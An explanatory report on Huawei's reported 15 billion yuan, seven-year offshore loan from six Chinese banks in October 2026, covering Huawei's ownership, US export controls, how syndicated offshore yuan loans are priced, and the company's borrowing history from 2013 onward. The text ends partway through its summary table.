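# Huawei's 15 billion yuan loan for AI chips (October 2026)

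## Huawei, its AI chips and how an offshore yuan loan works

Huawei is a Chinese company that makes telecoms network equipment, smartphones and Ascend AI processors. On 22 October 2026 Bloomberg, citing unnamed people, reported that Huawei had borrowed 15 billion yuan (about $2.25 billion) for seven years from six Chinese banks, largely to pay for AI chips. The Hong Kong business daily 信報財經新聞 relayed the report in *華為傳獲中資銀行150億人民幣離岸貸款*. The banks lent offshore yuan, which is Chinese currency that circulates outside mainland China and has its own interest rate.

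### The company and its owners

Ren Zhengfei and five partners founded Huawei in Shenzhen in 1987. Huawei's *Corporate Fact Sheet* lists a workforce of 213,000, 2025 revenue of 880.9 billion yuan ($126 billion) and a net profit of 68 billion yuan. About 70% of the revenue came from China, according to Huawei's regional breakdown. Networks and computing brought in 375 billion yuan and consumer devices 344 billion. The accounts do not report Ascend, Huawei's AI chip business, separately, so outsiders cannot work out from them what the chips earn. At the end of 2025, the company had borrowings of 239 billion yuan and 361 billion in cash and short-term investments. Borrowing another 15 billion would increase that debt by about 6%.

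Huawei is not listed on any stock exchange. The two legal shareholders of its parent company, Huawei Investment & Holding, are the company's trade union and Ren, who held about 0.59% at the end of 2025. Huawei says it is owned by 169,054 employees and retired beneficiaries. Under the rules in Huawei's *Shareholders & Representatives*, shareholding employees elect a commission of up to 115 representatives, with one vote per share. The commission then elects the board, with one vote per person.

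Whether this amounts to ownership is disputed. Balding and Clarke (2019), in *Who Owns Huawei?*, examined company registers, court cases and Chinese press reports and concluded that it does not. They found that employees hold a contractual right to a share of the profits. Employees cannot transfer this right, and when they leave the firm they give it up for a low fixed price. The actual shares belong to a trade union committee, and Balding and Clarke could find almost nothing about how it works internally. Chinese unions answer to higher union bodies, which answer to the Communist Party, so they reasoned that if Huawei's union works as others do, the company "may be deemed effectively state-owned".

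That conclusion depends heavily on its "if". Jiang Xisheng, chief secretary of Huawei's board, replied that the union's ordinary work and the shareholding scheme have separate funds and separate rules for liquidation, and that the employees would receive the share assets if the union failed. A later academic study, *Employee Ownership and Industrial Innovation*, also defends the company's account, partly based on interviews with its executives. The dispute is mostly about who controls Huawei. There is less dispute about the point that matters to a lender, which is who can hold the shares. Huawei told a Shanghai court in 2018 that only employees can. It therefore cannot raise money from outside shareholders as a listed company would, and has to rely on profits, its own staff and debt. According to press reports that Balding and Clarke collected, Huawei has raised between 10 and 26 billion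 yuan by selling virtual shares to employees, many of whom borrowed from Shenzhen banks to buy them. Neither account of the ownership makes the Chinese government liable for Huawei's debts.

Huawei's borrowing is also why outsiders can see its half-yearly accounts. In 2019 Huawei first applied to sell bonds publicly in China, and its prospectus revealed the profit of its device business, which it had never reported separately, according to EU Reporter's *#Huawei device unit profit surges*. The first sale raised 3 billion yuan, according to GlobalCapital's *Huawei gets hero's welcome after picking renminbi over dollars*. Huawei has kept selling bonds since, and it gives bond investors regular figures. It submitted its accounts for the first half of 2026 to the Beijing Financial Assets Exchange, according to Caixin Global's *Huawei Profit Plunges as R&D Spending Hits Record High* (2026).

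### AI chips and the Entity List

A computer stores an AI model as a very large set of numbers, and training or running the model consists mostly of multiplying and adding them. An AI chip does many of these operations at once. It sits idle when the numbers arrive too slowly, so designers place stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) right beside the processor. Huawei designs the Ascend chips, but it needs a supply of HBM and a foundry, a company that manufactures chips to other firms' designs. Foreign designers can use the most advanced foundries, those of Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing and Samsung. A person quoted in Yicai Global's *Huawei's First-Half Profit Falls by Over a Third on Record R&D Spending* said Chinese designers work under very different conditions. China's largest foundry is SMIC.

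Much of that difference stems from US export controls. Huawei has been on the US Commerce Department's Entity List since 2019, which means that exporting US goods, software or technology to it requires a licence. In 2020 the department extended the controls to certain foreign-made products whose makers use US technology or software (Ganglani, 2026, *Huawei convicted on 10 counts in U.S. trial*).

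Huawei has more demand for its Ascend chips than it can meet. Eric Xu, one of its rotating chairs, told reporters in September 2026 that the company lacked the capacity to supply even its Chinese customers. A loan can pay for wafers and memory only if manufacturers can produce them.

### How a syndicated loan works

A company can borrow a moderate sum from one bank through a bilateral loan. For a larger sum, it usually turns to several banks, because few want to risk that much on a single borrower. A syndicated loan is one loan that several banks provide on shared terms. When the borrower picks a small group of banks itself, bankers call it a club loan.

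The borrower, or a bank it has hired as arranger, first asks possible lenders whether they would take part, for how much and at what price. The parties then settle the terms, including the loan's size, currency, length and permitted uses. Each bank takes the proposal through its own credit approval and commits to a fixed share. After everyone has signed, the borrower draws the money, all at once or in stages, pays interest at regular intervals and finally repays the principal. One bank acts as agent, collecting the payments, dividing them among the lenders and passing on notices. A majority of the lenders can usually agree to change the terms, but some changes need all or nearly all of them, so a loan with many banks is awkward to amend.

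Syndicated loans in China also require less disclosure than bonds, according to Chambers' *Debt Finance 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers. A public bond comes with a prospectus, but a borrower and its banks normally keep their loan agreement private. Outsiders then learn of the loan from people who decline to be named, as they did in Huawei's case.

Suppose a firm borrows 100 million yuan from three banks, which commit 50, 30 and 20 million. The tenor, the time from signing to final repayment, is five years. The interest rate is a benchmark, a published market rate that moves up and down, plus a margin, which the contract fixes and which pays the banks for the risk of lending to this firm. Bankers quote the margin in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point. With the benchmark at 2% and a margin of 80 basis points, the firm pays 2.8%, or 2.8 million yuan in the first year. If the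 benchmark rises to 3%, the yearly interest rises to 3.8 million yuan, even though the firm is no riskier.

The firm's total payment depends on when it repays the principal. With a bullet repayment, it pays only interest until the last day, when it also repays the entire principal. With instalments, it repays part of the principal each year and pays interest on the rest. The table assumes the benchmark stays at 2%.

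| Payment at the end of | Bullet (million yuan) | Equal instalments (million yuan) |
|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 2.80 | 22.80 |
| Year 2 | 2.80 | 22.24 |
| Year 3 | 2.80 | 21.68 |
| Year 4 | 2.80 | 21.12 |
| Year 5 | 102.80 | 20.56 |
| Total | 114.00 | 108.40 |

The bullet loan costs 5.6 million yuan more in interest because the firm has use of the full sum for all five years. That may well be worth the extra interest for a company whose purchases will take years to earn back their cost. The risk comes in year five, when the firm must either have 100 million yuan available or refinance, which means taking out a new loan to repay the old one. If banks then want a margin of 150 basis points, the new loan will carry an interest rate of 3.5%. If they refuse to lend at all, the firm may be unable to repay its debt.

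Banks also charge upfront fees, so the margin alone understates what the loan costs the borrower. On the hypothetical bullet loan, a 0.5% fee spread over five years adds 10 basis points a year, raising the banks' "all-in" return over the benchmark from 80 to 90 basis points.

Large companies routinely refinance their debt. In the first half of 2026, Huawei raised 18.0 billion yuan from new bonds and spent 17.7 billion redeeming old ones, according to *华为上半年营收同比增10%至4678亿，归母净利234亿，研发投入超1200亿* (李, 2026).

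### Yuan outside mainland China

China restricts the movement of money across its border, and for a long time very little of its currency, the yuan or renminbi, left the country. That changed in 2009, when the authorities began to let companies settle foreign trade in yuan. A mainland importer could pay a supplier in yuan, the supplier could deposit it in a Hong Kong bank, and the bank could lend it out. Because the border controls remain, yuan held offshore still does not mix freely with yuan inside China. Traders use two codes for the currency, CNY onshore and CNH offshore, and their exchange rates and interest rates can differ.

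Hong Kong has the largest pool of offshore yuan. Yuan deposits and certificates of deposit there total 1.10 trillion yuan, slightly below the 2014 peak, and yuan loans reached 0.93 trillion in 2025, according to *From Gateway to Offshore RMB Hub* (2026) by AMRO, the economic research office that serves Southeast Asia, China, Japan and South Korea. Huawei's 15 billion yuan loan would equal about 1.6% of those loans.

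Companies borrowed yuan offshore because it was cheap. Baidu and Tencent, two Chinese internet companies, sold 23.4 billion yuan of offshore yuan bonds, nicknamed "dim sum bonds", in roughly the first nine months of 2025 to fund AI, according to Bloomberg's *Tencent, Baidu Sell Record Dim Sum Bonds for Cheap Funding* (2025). Bank lending grew even more abruptly, from about 20% of Hong Kong banks' yuan deposits in September 2022 to more than 90% by June 2025, according to *Enhancing the liquidity facilities to further support renminbi business* (2025) from the Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA), which acts as the city's central bank. The paper adds that companies increasingly wanted longer loans.

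Banks that have lent out nine-tenths of their deposits have little left for another large borrower, so the authorities supplied more yuan. Since October 2025 an HKMA facility has passed yuan from the mainland to banks in Hong Kong, which told the HKMA that the money was stable and relatively cheap, according to HKMA's *Enhancing cross-border renminbi usage to support the real economy* (2026). In July 2026 the facility grew from 200 billion to 500 billion yuan and began to offer funds for up to three years, under HKMA's *New Measures to Support the Development of Hong Kong's Fixed Income* (2026). A bank that used three-year money to fund a seven-year loan would still have to renew that funding twice, possibly at a higher interest rate.

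An offshore yuan loan uses yuan held outside mainland China and is booked there, but the lender can be Chinese. A Chinese bank can lend to the same customer onshore from its Shenzhen branch and offshore from its Hong Kong branch. Banks price onshore loans off the Loan Prime Rate, which stood at 3.00% for one year and 3.50% for more than five years after a cut in May 2025. Offshore yuan loans commonly follow Hong Kong interbank rates. The paperwork also differs. According to Chambers, an onshore syndicate can start from a China Banking Association template, while cross-border loans usually follow international standard documents under Hong Kong or English law. A mainland company that borrows from abroad may also have to register the debt with the foreign exchange regulator and, if a foreign institution lends for more than a year, with the state planning agency.

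Huawei earns most of its revenue in China, so an advantage of borrowing offshore yuan instead of dollars is that a fall in the yuan does not make the debt harder to repay.

### State-owned commercial banks

Bank of China, China Construction Bank and Industrial and Commercial Bank of China (ICBC), three of the six reported lenders, are state-owned commercial banks. They take deposits from the public and lend for profit, and their shares trade in Hong Kong and Shanghai, but the Chinese state holds a controlling stake in each and has the decisive say over who runs them. China also has policy banks, such as the Export-Import Bank of China, which exist to finance government aims. Commercial banks have to repay depositors and account for bad loans, and a loan from one is a debt with interest even when the state controls the bank.

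State control can still affect how such a bank treats a customer. *ICBC helped Huawei spirit $1B out of London days after US indictment* (Alecci, 2026) uses confidential bank records to reconstruct events on a Saturday in February 2019, five days after US prosecutors unsealed charges against Huawei. Managers at ICBC's London branch called in nine bankers to move $1.3 billion for the company, and the staff met the request within hours. The transfer was legal, but the branch bypassed its usual checks for a client that mattered to Beijing. Although this is good evidence that the bank favoured Huawei, it is weak support for the idea that Huawei gets cheap credit, because the cash already belonged to the company. ICBC was not risking its own money, as it does when it lends for seven years.

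## The October 2026 loan: terms, lenders and likely cost

Six Chinese banks lent Huawei the 15 billion yuan, but press reports have named only three: ICBC, Bank of China and China Construction Bank. 信報財經新聞 relayed an account that Huawei had held exploratory talks with several multinational banks before settling on this group. If the parties signed the seven-year loan in October 2026, the final repayment is due in October 2033.

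### One report and its retellings

Nearly everything known about the terms comes from one Bloomberg article, "Huawei gets $2.3 billion offshore loan as chip spending soars", published on 22 October. Other outlets repeated it within hours without adding evidence, but the versions differ on what the money is for.

信報財經新聞 gave two purposes for the loan: soaring spending on chips for AI projects, and general corporate purposes. The Shanghai news site 观察者网 (2026), in *时隔六年，华为再获150亿离岸银团贷款*, relayed the same Bloomberg article a day later and gave only general corporate purposes. The difference could come from a translation error, because Bloomberg's headline presents the chip spending as something happening while Huawei borrowed, and a translator could easily mistake that for the loan's purpose. But the Hong Kong version describes the money as "also" going to general purposes, which suggests that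 the original listed two uses. Chips were probably one stated purpose, but the evidence is weaker than the headlines imply.

Outlets further from the original report were more definite. Rockweew (2026), in *Huawei obtém US$ 2,3 bilhões em empréstimo de seis bancos chineses*, a Brazilian article based on the news site Huawei Central, described the loan as funding specifically for the Ascend line. In Chile, Romero (2026), in *Huawei obtiene préstamo por US$2.300 millones de bancos estatales chinos*, described the exploratory talks with foreign banks as "intense" negotiations and called all six lenders state banks. They may well all be state banks, since the state has a stake in most large Chinese banks, but this remains a guess while three of the names are unknown. The trade paper DIGITIMES (2026) repeated the amount and the tenor and offered another explanation, that research spending and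 memory costs had pushed Huawei to borrow.

The original report gives specific details, and Bloomberg's earlier coverage of a Huawei loan offers some reason to trust it. In July 2019 an anonymous source told Bloomberg that Huawei was about to borrow $1.5 billion from Chinese banks, as TechNode (2019) reported. By November, Bloomberg's loan data showed that Huawei had raised HK$11.7 billion, or $1.49 billion, from five Chinese banks, according to Caixin Global (2019). The source was right about the size of the loan and the type of lender, though this check is imperfect because the later figure also came from Bloomberg.

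Neither 信報財經新聞 nor 观察者网 quotes Huawei or any of the banks. The lack of comment is weak evidence either way, since Huawei also declined to comment when Bloomberg asked about loan talks in 2019. Huawei's 2026 accounts will be a better test. If the company drew the money before the end of the year, its long-term borrowings should include it, although new bonds and repayments of older loans could make it hard to identify.

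### Why "for AI chips" is a loose description

In project finance, a bank may release money only against invoices for a particular project, such as a power station. By contrast, a loan for "general corporate purposes" can cover almost any lawful business expense, including wages, rent, research, stocks of components and the repayment of old debt. The African Export-Import Bank, a multilateral lender based in Cairo, is raising a $1 billion loan. One part, of up to $600 million, is for maturing debts, asset growth and general corporate purposes, according to 金融界's *人民币融资火到非洲，10亿美元银团贷浮出水面* (2026).

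Even a narrower wording would reveal little about the loan's effect, because Huawei can use the loan in place of its own cash. Suppose Huawei had already planned to spend 15 billion yuan of its own cash on wafers and memory. It could pay the suppliers with the loan instead and spend the cash on a new phone. The whole loan would have gone to chips, but Huawei would have bought no more chips than it had planned. The loan is "for AI chips" in a meaningful sense only if Huawei would have bought fewer without it. To judge that, an outsider would need to know Huawei's spending plans and how short of cash it was.

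Huawei's other spending makes the label even less precise. The company spent 121 billion yuan on research and development in the first half of 2026, about eight times the loan. Only some of that research concerns chips, and a loan purpose clause that allows both chip research and other research would not show which one the money funded.

"Chip spending" is ambiguous too, because Huawei pays for the parts and manufacturing of the Ascend processors it sells to customers and also needs processors for its own cloud business. In September 2026 Zhou Yuefeng, head of Huawei Cloud, announced that the company would start selling computing on Ascend 950 clusters outside China on 30 November, as 观察者网 noted in its article on the loan. A seven-year loan suits data-centre chips better than chips for sale, because they earn back their cost slowly through rental fees, while chips for sale bring in money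 when the customer pays. None of the published accounts specifies which kind of spending the banks were asked to fund, or how much of the 15 billion yuan is for chips.

### Terms that remain private

Huawei has not disclosed the interest rate or the detailed arrangements for the money, 观察者网 reported. The published accounts also give no margin, benchmark or fee. It is unclear from them whether the rate is fixed for seven years or moves with the market, which determines whether Huawei or the lenders would bear the loss if offshore yuan rates rise.

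The repayment schedule is also unknown. With equal yearly instalments, Huawei would have to repay about 2.1 billion yuan by the end of the first year, making the loan much less useful for a long investment than if it repaid all the principal in 2033. The schedule affects the total interest more than any plausible error in the rate would, as the calculation below shows. It is also unclear whether Huawei drew the full amount on signing or can draw it in stages as it places orders.

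The accounts also omit the names of the other three banks and the share each of the six took. If the six split the loan equally, each lent 2.5 billion yuan. But large state banks often take more than smaller syndicate members, and an uneven split would show which banks wanted the business most.

The borrower is Huawei Technologies, the main operating company, which belongs to Huawei Investment & Holding. A guarantee from the parent would give the banks a legal claim on it if the subsidiary failed to pay. According to Caixin Global, the parent was to provide a letter of comfort in the loan talks of November 2019. In this weaker form of support, a parent typically acknowledges the debt and states that it intends to support its subsidiary, usually without a binding promise to pay. Lenders accept such a letter when they trust the borrower or want its business enough. The kind of support the 2026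 lenders obtained, if any, would help show how they saw the risk.

### Why Huawei borrowed yuan

Yuan interest rates were less than half of dollar rates when Huawei signed. Chinese issuers paid an average of 2.34% on new offshore yuan bonds in October 2026 and about 5% on fixed-rate dollar bonds, according to *中企出海融资大换仓* (王, 2026). Some leading companies paid over 6% on long dollar bonds. The difference reflects a gap of more than three percentage points between the yields on ten-year US and Chinese government bonds. In October, 61% of the bonds Chinese companies sold offshore were in yuan.

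Large internet companies were borrowing in offshore yuan before Huawei's loan. Tencent sold offshore yuan bonds in September 2025, its first bond sale in four years, Bloomberg reported. It has since sold 41 billion yuan of such bonds in four issues during 2026, 王 reports. One of them, in June, raised 15 billion yuan, the same amount as Huawei's loan. Baidu, Alibaba, JD.com, Meituan and Kuaishou also sold offshore yuan bonds, and the leading technology companies together have raised more than 93 billion yuan this way since the start of 2025. Investors bid for about three times the amount JD.com offered in April.

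These sales are good evidence that a large Chinese technology company could raise offshore yuan cheaply in 2026, but weaker evidence that the borrowing was for AI. Zhang Qiongwen, an analyst at the rating agency 东方金诚, told 王 that the surge in AI investment immediately triggered the internet companies' bonds, because data centres are expensive and take years to pay for themselves. Yet the companies said they would use the money from this year's bonds mainly to repay existing debt, refinance and fund general business. Huawei's loan is likewise linked to AI but has a very broad purpose.

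The difference between 2.34% and 5% also overstates what a company saves by borrowing in yuan. A borrower that owes dollars but earns yuan gains when the yuan rises, because each dollar then costs less to repay. If the yuan strengthened by about 2.6% a year, from roughly 6.7 per dollar to 5.6 over seven years, dollar debt at 5% would cost no more than yuan debt at 2.34%. A company can remove the uncertainty by agreeing an exchange rate in advance, but banks build the interest gap into the price of such contracts, so most of the apparent saving disappears.

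The yuan's rise during 2026, which Zhang counted as a further advantage of borrowing in yuan, can both help and hurt a borrower. A rising currency attracts investors to yuan bonds, which helps to keep their interest rates low, but it also makes yuan debt more expensive to repay relative to dollar debt.

The stronger reason to borrow in yuan is that Huawei earns most of its revenue in China, so it gets a low rate without taking on exchange-rate risk or paying to hedge it. The HKMA's enlarged facility may also have made offshore yuan easier for the six lenders to obtain. Dollar payments normally pass through banks in the United States, where Huawei has legal reasons to be careful.

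No published account explains why Huawei borrowed offshore when it could have borrowed yuan from the same banks in Shenzhen. One plausible motive is that yuan already outside the mainland can pay foreign suppliers or fund the overseas cloud business without first passing through China's capital controls. Borrowing costs may have been another.

### An estimate of the interest

The interest rate is not public, but each percentage point on 15 billion yuan would cost Huawei 150 million yuan a year, or 1.05 billion over seven years if it repays all the principal at the end. If it repays in seven equal yearly instalments, its average debt would be about 8.6 billion yuan, and each percentage point would cost 600 million in total.

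Recent bonds are the best guide to the rate. Meituan, a food delivery company, borrowed 8 billion offshore yuan in October 2026 at 2.50% for five years and 3.10% for ten, according to 王. A straight line between those two points gives 2.74% for seven years, which the table uses as its central estimate. The low case uses the October bond average, and the high case uses the onshore prime rate for loans of more than five years. The dollar row is for comparison and ignores exchange rates. All the figures are estimates and assume that the rate stays constant and that Huawei drew the full sum at the start.

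| Assumed rate | Basis | Interest in first year (million yuan) | Seven-year total, bullet (billion yuan) | Seven-year total, equal instalments (billion yuan) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.34% | Average offshore yuan bond, October 2026 | 351 | 2.46 | 1.40 |
| 2.74% | Meituan's bonds, adjusted to seven years | 411 | 2.88 | 1.64 |
| 3.50% | Onshore prime rate, over five years | 525 | 3.68 | 2.10 |
| 5.00% | Typical dollar bond of a Chinese issuer | 750 | 5.25 | 3.00 |

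Past loan margins offer a rough check. Huawei reportedly agreed to pay 130 basis points over the Hong Kong interbank rate on a five-year loan in 2019, according to TechNode. With that margin, the central estimate would imply a benchmark of about 1.4%. A benchmark of 2% would bring the total to 3.3%, still inside the range in the table. Margins of this size are still in use. The African Export-Import Bank, whose credit ratings are in the lower part of investment grade, plans to pay 125 basis points over the US overnight rate on the dollar part of its loan, 金融界 reports. That margin is for three years and in another currency, so it is weak evidence of what six Chinese banks would charge Huawei. The bank will pay a fixed rate on the yuan part of the same loan, so Huawei's rate may also be fixed.

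A rate of 2.74% may be too low, because banks cannot sell a loan as easily as investors can sell a bond, and US sanctions make Huawei harder to lend to than Meituan. An upfront fee of 0.5% would add 75 million yuan, or about 7 basis points a year. But Huawei held far more cash and short-term investments than debt at the end of 2025, and state-controlled banks may have accepted a lower rate to keep an important customer. A range of 2.3% to 3.5% seems reasonable, which leaves somewhat more room for error above 2.74% than below it.

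The uncertainty about the interest rate hardly matters to Huawei. First-year interest of 411 million yuan is about 0.6% of its 2025 net profit, and an error of a full percentage point in the rate would change that share by 0.2 percentage points. Having the money until 2033 is probably worth more to the company than a slightly lower rate, unless the banks required it to repay most of the loan much sooner.

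## Huawei's earlier loans: from global banks to Chinese ones

ICBC, Bank of China and China Construction Bank, the three named lenders in the October 2026 loan, were already lending to Huawei offshore in 2015. They were then part of a group of 25 banks, most of them foreign, but by 2019 only Chinese banks remained.

### Borrowing from global banks, 2013 to 2018

In August 2013 Huawei arranged five-year loans worth $1.5 billion, denominated in dollars and euros. Half was a term loan, repaid on a set schedule, and half was a revolving credit facility, which Huawei could draw, repay and draw again. Huawei could use the money for general corporate purposes or to refinance existing debt, according to Converge Digest's *Huawei Secures $1.5 Billion Loan* (2013). Connectivity Business News reported that the banks included ANZ, Citigroup, DBS, HSBC and Standard Chartered.

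A year later Huawei's European subsidiary obtained a five-year, $1.6 billion revolving credit facility that could be extended twice, by a year each time. Converge Digest's *Huawei's European Operations Lands US$1.6 Billion Loan* (2014) lists nine lenders, none of them Chinese, including Deutsche Bank, BNP Paribas and Royal Bank of Scotland.

Huawei (2015) announced its next loan, $1.5 billion for five years, in July 2015. Four of the 25 banks were from mainland China. Bank of China and ICBC, through their Hong Kong subsidiaries, were among the 12 banks that led the loan, and China Construction Bank and Bank of Communications joined at a lower rank. J.P. Morgan also lent, and a Citigroup company acted as agent.

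Foreign banks were still the majority in December 2017, making up 25 of the 27 lenders in another $1.5 billion loan, according to TechGraph's *Huawei Technologies gauges interest among lenders for a loan up to $1.5bn*. In September 2018 Huawei borrowed $1.5 billion for five years from ten banks, seven of them international. The Chinese banks may have lent a larger share of the money than their numbers suggest.

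At least one foreign bank, HSBC, had left by then. It took part in the 2013, 2014 and 2015 loans but ended its relationship with Huawei in 2017 over concerns about the company's business practices. KrASIA's *Huawei said to be in talks with banks* cites the US indictment of Huawei as the source for this. But so many other foreign banks lent in December 2017 that HSBC's departure looks like an exception. The general retreat came between September 2018 and July 2019.

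### The loan of July 2019

Huawei's legal position worsened quickly during those months. Canada detained its chief financial officer, Meng Wanzhou, at the United States' request. US prosecutors unsealed their indictment in January 2019, and in May the Commerce Department put the company on the Entity List.

Around the turn of 2019, Huawei borrowed 14 billion yuan, about $2 billion, from five Chinese banks. Min's *Huawei sought loan financing equivalent to $1.5 billion* cites a Bloomberg report that Huawei signed the loan in December 2018. An earlier Bloomberg article, published by Caixin Global as *Huawei Seeks $1 Billion in First Big Funding Test After U.S. Ban* (2019), implies January 2019. Perhaps Huawei signed in one month and received the money in the next. The absence of foreign banks is weak evidence that they were avoiding Huawei, because Chinese banks would have been the natural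 lenders for an onshore loan anyway.

Huawei was also bringing cash back to China. Alecci found that ICBC's London branch moved $1.3 billion for the company in February 2019, and that the bank recorded it as "emergency cash". A senior officer at the branch later told an internal auditor that the urgency was probably due to the bad news about Huawei.

In May 2019, about a week after the Entity List decision, Huawei began asking a small group of banks for about $1 billion offshore. Two months later it had raised HK$11.7 billion ($1.49 billion), all from Chinese banks. Zhong and Lee (2019) reported in *Huawei's Unusual $1.5 Billion Loan Involves Only Chinese Banks* that it would be Huawei's first offshore syndicated loan on record without an international bank. Later Bloomberg data showed five lenders. The press reports do not name them, and TechGraph described the deal as highly secretive.

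The loan had a five-year part and a seven-year part, each with the principal due in full at the end. Huawei offered the banks 130 basis points over the Hong Kong interbank rate on the five-year part and 160 on the seven-year part, including fees. The extra 30 basis points would cost Huawei HK$3 million a year on each HK$1 billion. How Huawei divided the HK$11.7 billion between the two parts is unknown, which matters for the refinancing question below.

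Zhong and Lee reported that the five-year price was higher than that of the similar loan in September 2018, so the Chinese banks did not match the terms Huawei had before the US restrictions. They may still have charged less than foreign banks would have for the same risk, but there is no foreign offer to compare.

Cindy Lam, an analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence, told Zhong and Lee that some foreign banks might be holding back because of the US curbs, and that Huawei would not need them if Chinese banks provided the money. TechGraph's reporting supports refusal by foreign banks as the main reason for Huawei's move to Chinese ones. A Hong Kong banker at an international bank said in November 2019 that the bank was "not giving a straight 'No' like last time". Huawei also went back to international banks that month, which would be odd if it had preferred to do without them. The exploratory talks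 with multinational banks before the October 2026 loan, which 信報財經新聞 relayed, suggest that Huawei still wanted the option of borrowing from them.

### The late-2019 approach and the 2020 loan

In November 2019 Huawei sought up to $1.5 billion more, again for five and seven years, with the principal due in full at the end of each term and at about the same prices as in July. The borrower was to be Huawei Technologies Coöperatief, a subsidiary that had also borrowed in 2015. The loan could be in Hong Kong dollars, US dollars or euros, and Huawei wanted to complete it by the end of the year. The US government had just extended a temporary permission for American firms to sell to Huawei, which TechGraph counted as good news for the loan, but some international lenders were still hesitant. The Hong Kong banker who no longer ruled out lending considered Huawei financially resilient, but said the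 bank remained very cautious while the US ban was in place.

In January 2020 Huawei was reportedly in talks to raise $2 billion abroad, half in loans and half in bonds (DW, 2020).

Huawei's last offshore syndicated loan before 2026 was for HK$11.8 billion (about $1.5 billion), in 2020. It was probably the deal that Huawei had begun to arrange in November, because the amount matches the upper limit of that request and Hong Kong dollars were one of the three currencies under discussion. The matching amount is limited evidence, however, since Huawei borrowed about $1.5 billion almost every time it went to this market. No available account links the loan to the November request or names the lenders, so it is unclear whether any foreign bank returned.

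The maturity is uncertain for the same reason. If the 2020 loan kept the five- and seven-year terms Huawei had asked for, the first part came due in 2025 and the second will come due in 2027, neither of which is close to October 2026.

### Bonds and bank loans inside China

Huawei began selling notes in mainland China in October 2019, while it was looking for that loan. By March 2021 it had sold 23 billion yuan of them, according to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times in *Huawei issues new tranche of 4 billion yuan notes* (2021). Ren Zhengfei gave the loss of easy access to Western banks as one reason for the sales. The notes were also a cheap way to borrow. In April 2020 Huawei offered five-year notes at between 2.8% and 3.4% interest, according to Tang's *Huawei Issues CNY2 Billion of Medium-Term Notes, Third Lot This Year* (2020).

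Huawei also sought more money from its staff. In 2020 it changed its rules to let employees with at least five years' service buy virtual shares worth up to a quarter of their income over those years, according to DW. Huawei said at the time that about 90% of its funding over the previous five years had come from its own business and the rest from outside.

By spring 2025 Huawei was selling bonds routinely. Its 2024 report to bond investors lists 14 notes worth 48 billion yuan. Half of that sum was in notes with terms of three to ten years and interest rates of 2.48% to 3.45%. The other half was in six short-term notes that Huawei sold in March and April 2025 at rates of 1.52% to 1.76%, all due by the end of that year. The longest note runs until 2034, so Huawei could already borrow in China for more than seven years, though it raised only 1 billion yuan that way.

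Huawei kept using its Chinese banks when it moved from loans to bonds. The underwriters, which arrange a bond's sale to investors, included at least one of ICBC, Bank of China and China Construction Bank for each of the 14 notes. The other underwriters were Agricultural Bank of China, Bank of Communications, Industrial Bank, Shanghai Pudong Development Bank and China Development Bank, a policy bank. The three unnamed lenders of October 2026 may well be among these banks, but that is a guess.

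Bonds were also the smaller part of Huawei's domestic borrowing. At the end of 2018 the company had 37 billion yuan of unsecured bank loans. By the end of 2025 its long-term borrowings alone were 220 billion yuan, of which 200 billion carried floating rates averaging 2.29%, according to its annual report, *2025年年度报告*. The listed notes all pay fixed rates, so the floating-rate debt is almost certainly bank loans, and the low average rate suggests that most of it is in yuan. Huawei therefore borrowed heavily from banks during its six years away from the offshore loan market. The 2.29% average is slightly below the lowest rate estimated above for the new loan, which is a reason to favour the lower half of that range.

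### Was the new loan a refinancing?

The seven-year part of the July 2019 loan would have matured in July 2026, three months before news of the new loan. The two may be connected, since both are offshore loans from Chinese banks and the new one has the same seven-year term as the part that was due. The new loan's stated purpose is also broad enough to include repaying debt. Huawei could have repaid the old loan from its own cash in July and used the new loan to replace that cash in October.

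The amounts fit less well. The 2019 loan of HK$11.7 billion is worth about 10 billion yuan at the exchange rate implied by the new loan. Even if all of it had run for seven years, replacing it would use only two-thirds of the 15 billion yuan, or one-third if half of it had.

Huawei's accounts make a large repayment of its 2019 loan in July 2026 look unlikely. At the end of 2025 the company had 19.4 billion yuan of borrowings due within a year, which should include anything still owed on that loan, due in July. In the first half of 2026 it spent 17.7 billion yuan redeeming bonds, as 李 reported. If all those bonds were in the year-end figure, only 1.7 billion yuan of other debt was due in 2026, about a ninth of the new loan.

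This calculation would be wrong if some of the redeemed bonds were short-term notes that Huawei had sold earlier in the same half-year. But another figure in the annual report supports it. Long-term fixed-rate borrowings fell by 18.7 billion yuan during 2025 while floating-rate ones rose slightly, as one would expect if a large amount of fixed-rate bonds had come within a year of maturity. The 2019 loan cannot explain the fall because it had a floating rate. Probably either most of that loan was in the five-year part, which was due in 2024, or Huawei had repaid it early.

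The loan could still be for a different kind of refinancing. If many of the bonds Huawei sold in the first half of 2026 were as short-term as the spring 2025 notes, they would fall due in the second half of the year, and a seven-year loan could replace them with much longer-term funding. The maturity dates of the 2026 bonds would help to establish whether this is the case.

No available source confirms that Huawei took the 2026 loan to refinance its 2019 loan or to replace short-term bonds. In 2013 Huawei openly listed refinancing among the purposes of its loan, but accounts of the 2026 loan mention only chips and general purposes. Judging by those accounts, refinancing the 2019 loan was at most a minor motive, and replacing short-term bonds is a more plausible one.

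### What "first offshore loan since 2020" leaves out

In December 2025, five years after the 2020 loan and ten months before the new one, Huawei received financing from outside mainland China. The Malaysian bank AmBank provided 350 million ringgit ($85 million) to Huawei's Malaysian subsidiary. Gao and Hsiao report in *Malaysian bank extends financing to Huawei Malaysia for digital infrastructure* that the money was to support digital infrastructure, including the country's second 5G network.

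The two claims are compatible if "offshore loan" means a syndicated loan, the kind in Bloomberg's records of Huawei's borrowing. Those records can easily miss a single bank's financing of a local subsidiary. There may be other such cases, so the gap in offshore syndicated loans from 2020 to 2026 does not prove that Huawei raised nothing abroad.

AmBank's financing also shows that at least one foreign bank was willing to deal with the group in 2025. It is weak evidence that global banks would lend to the parent company, because the sum was less than 4% of the October 2026 loan and was tied to local projects. A bank with a large business in the United States would also risk more by dealing with Huawei.

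### Huawei's borrowing before October 2026

The table lists the loans and bonds described above. A dash marks a term missing from the available reports, and "bp" means basis points.

| Date | Amount | Currency | Tenor | Lenders or type of debt | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2013 | $1.5 billion equivalent | US dollars and euros | 5 years | International banks | – |
| August 2014 | $1.6 billion | US dollars | 5 years, two 1-year extensions possible | 9 international banks | – |
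| July 2015 | $1.5 billion | US dollars | 5 years | 25 banks, 4 of them mainland Chinese | – |
| December 2017 | $1.5 billion | – | – | 27 banks, 25 of them non-Chinese | – |
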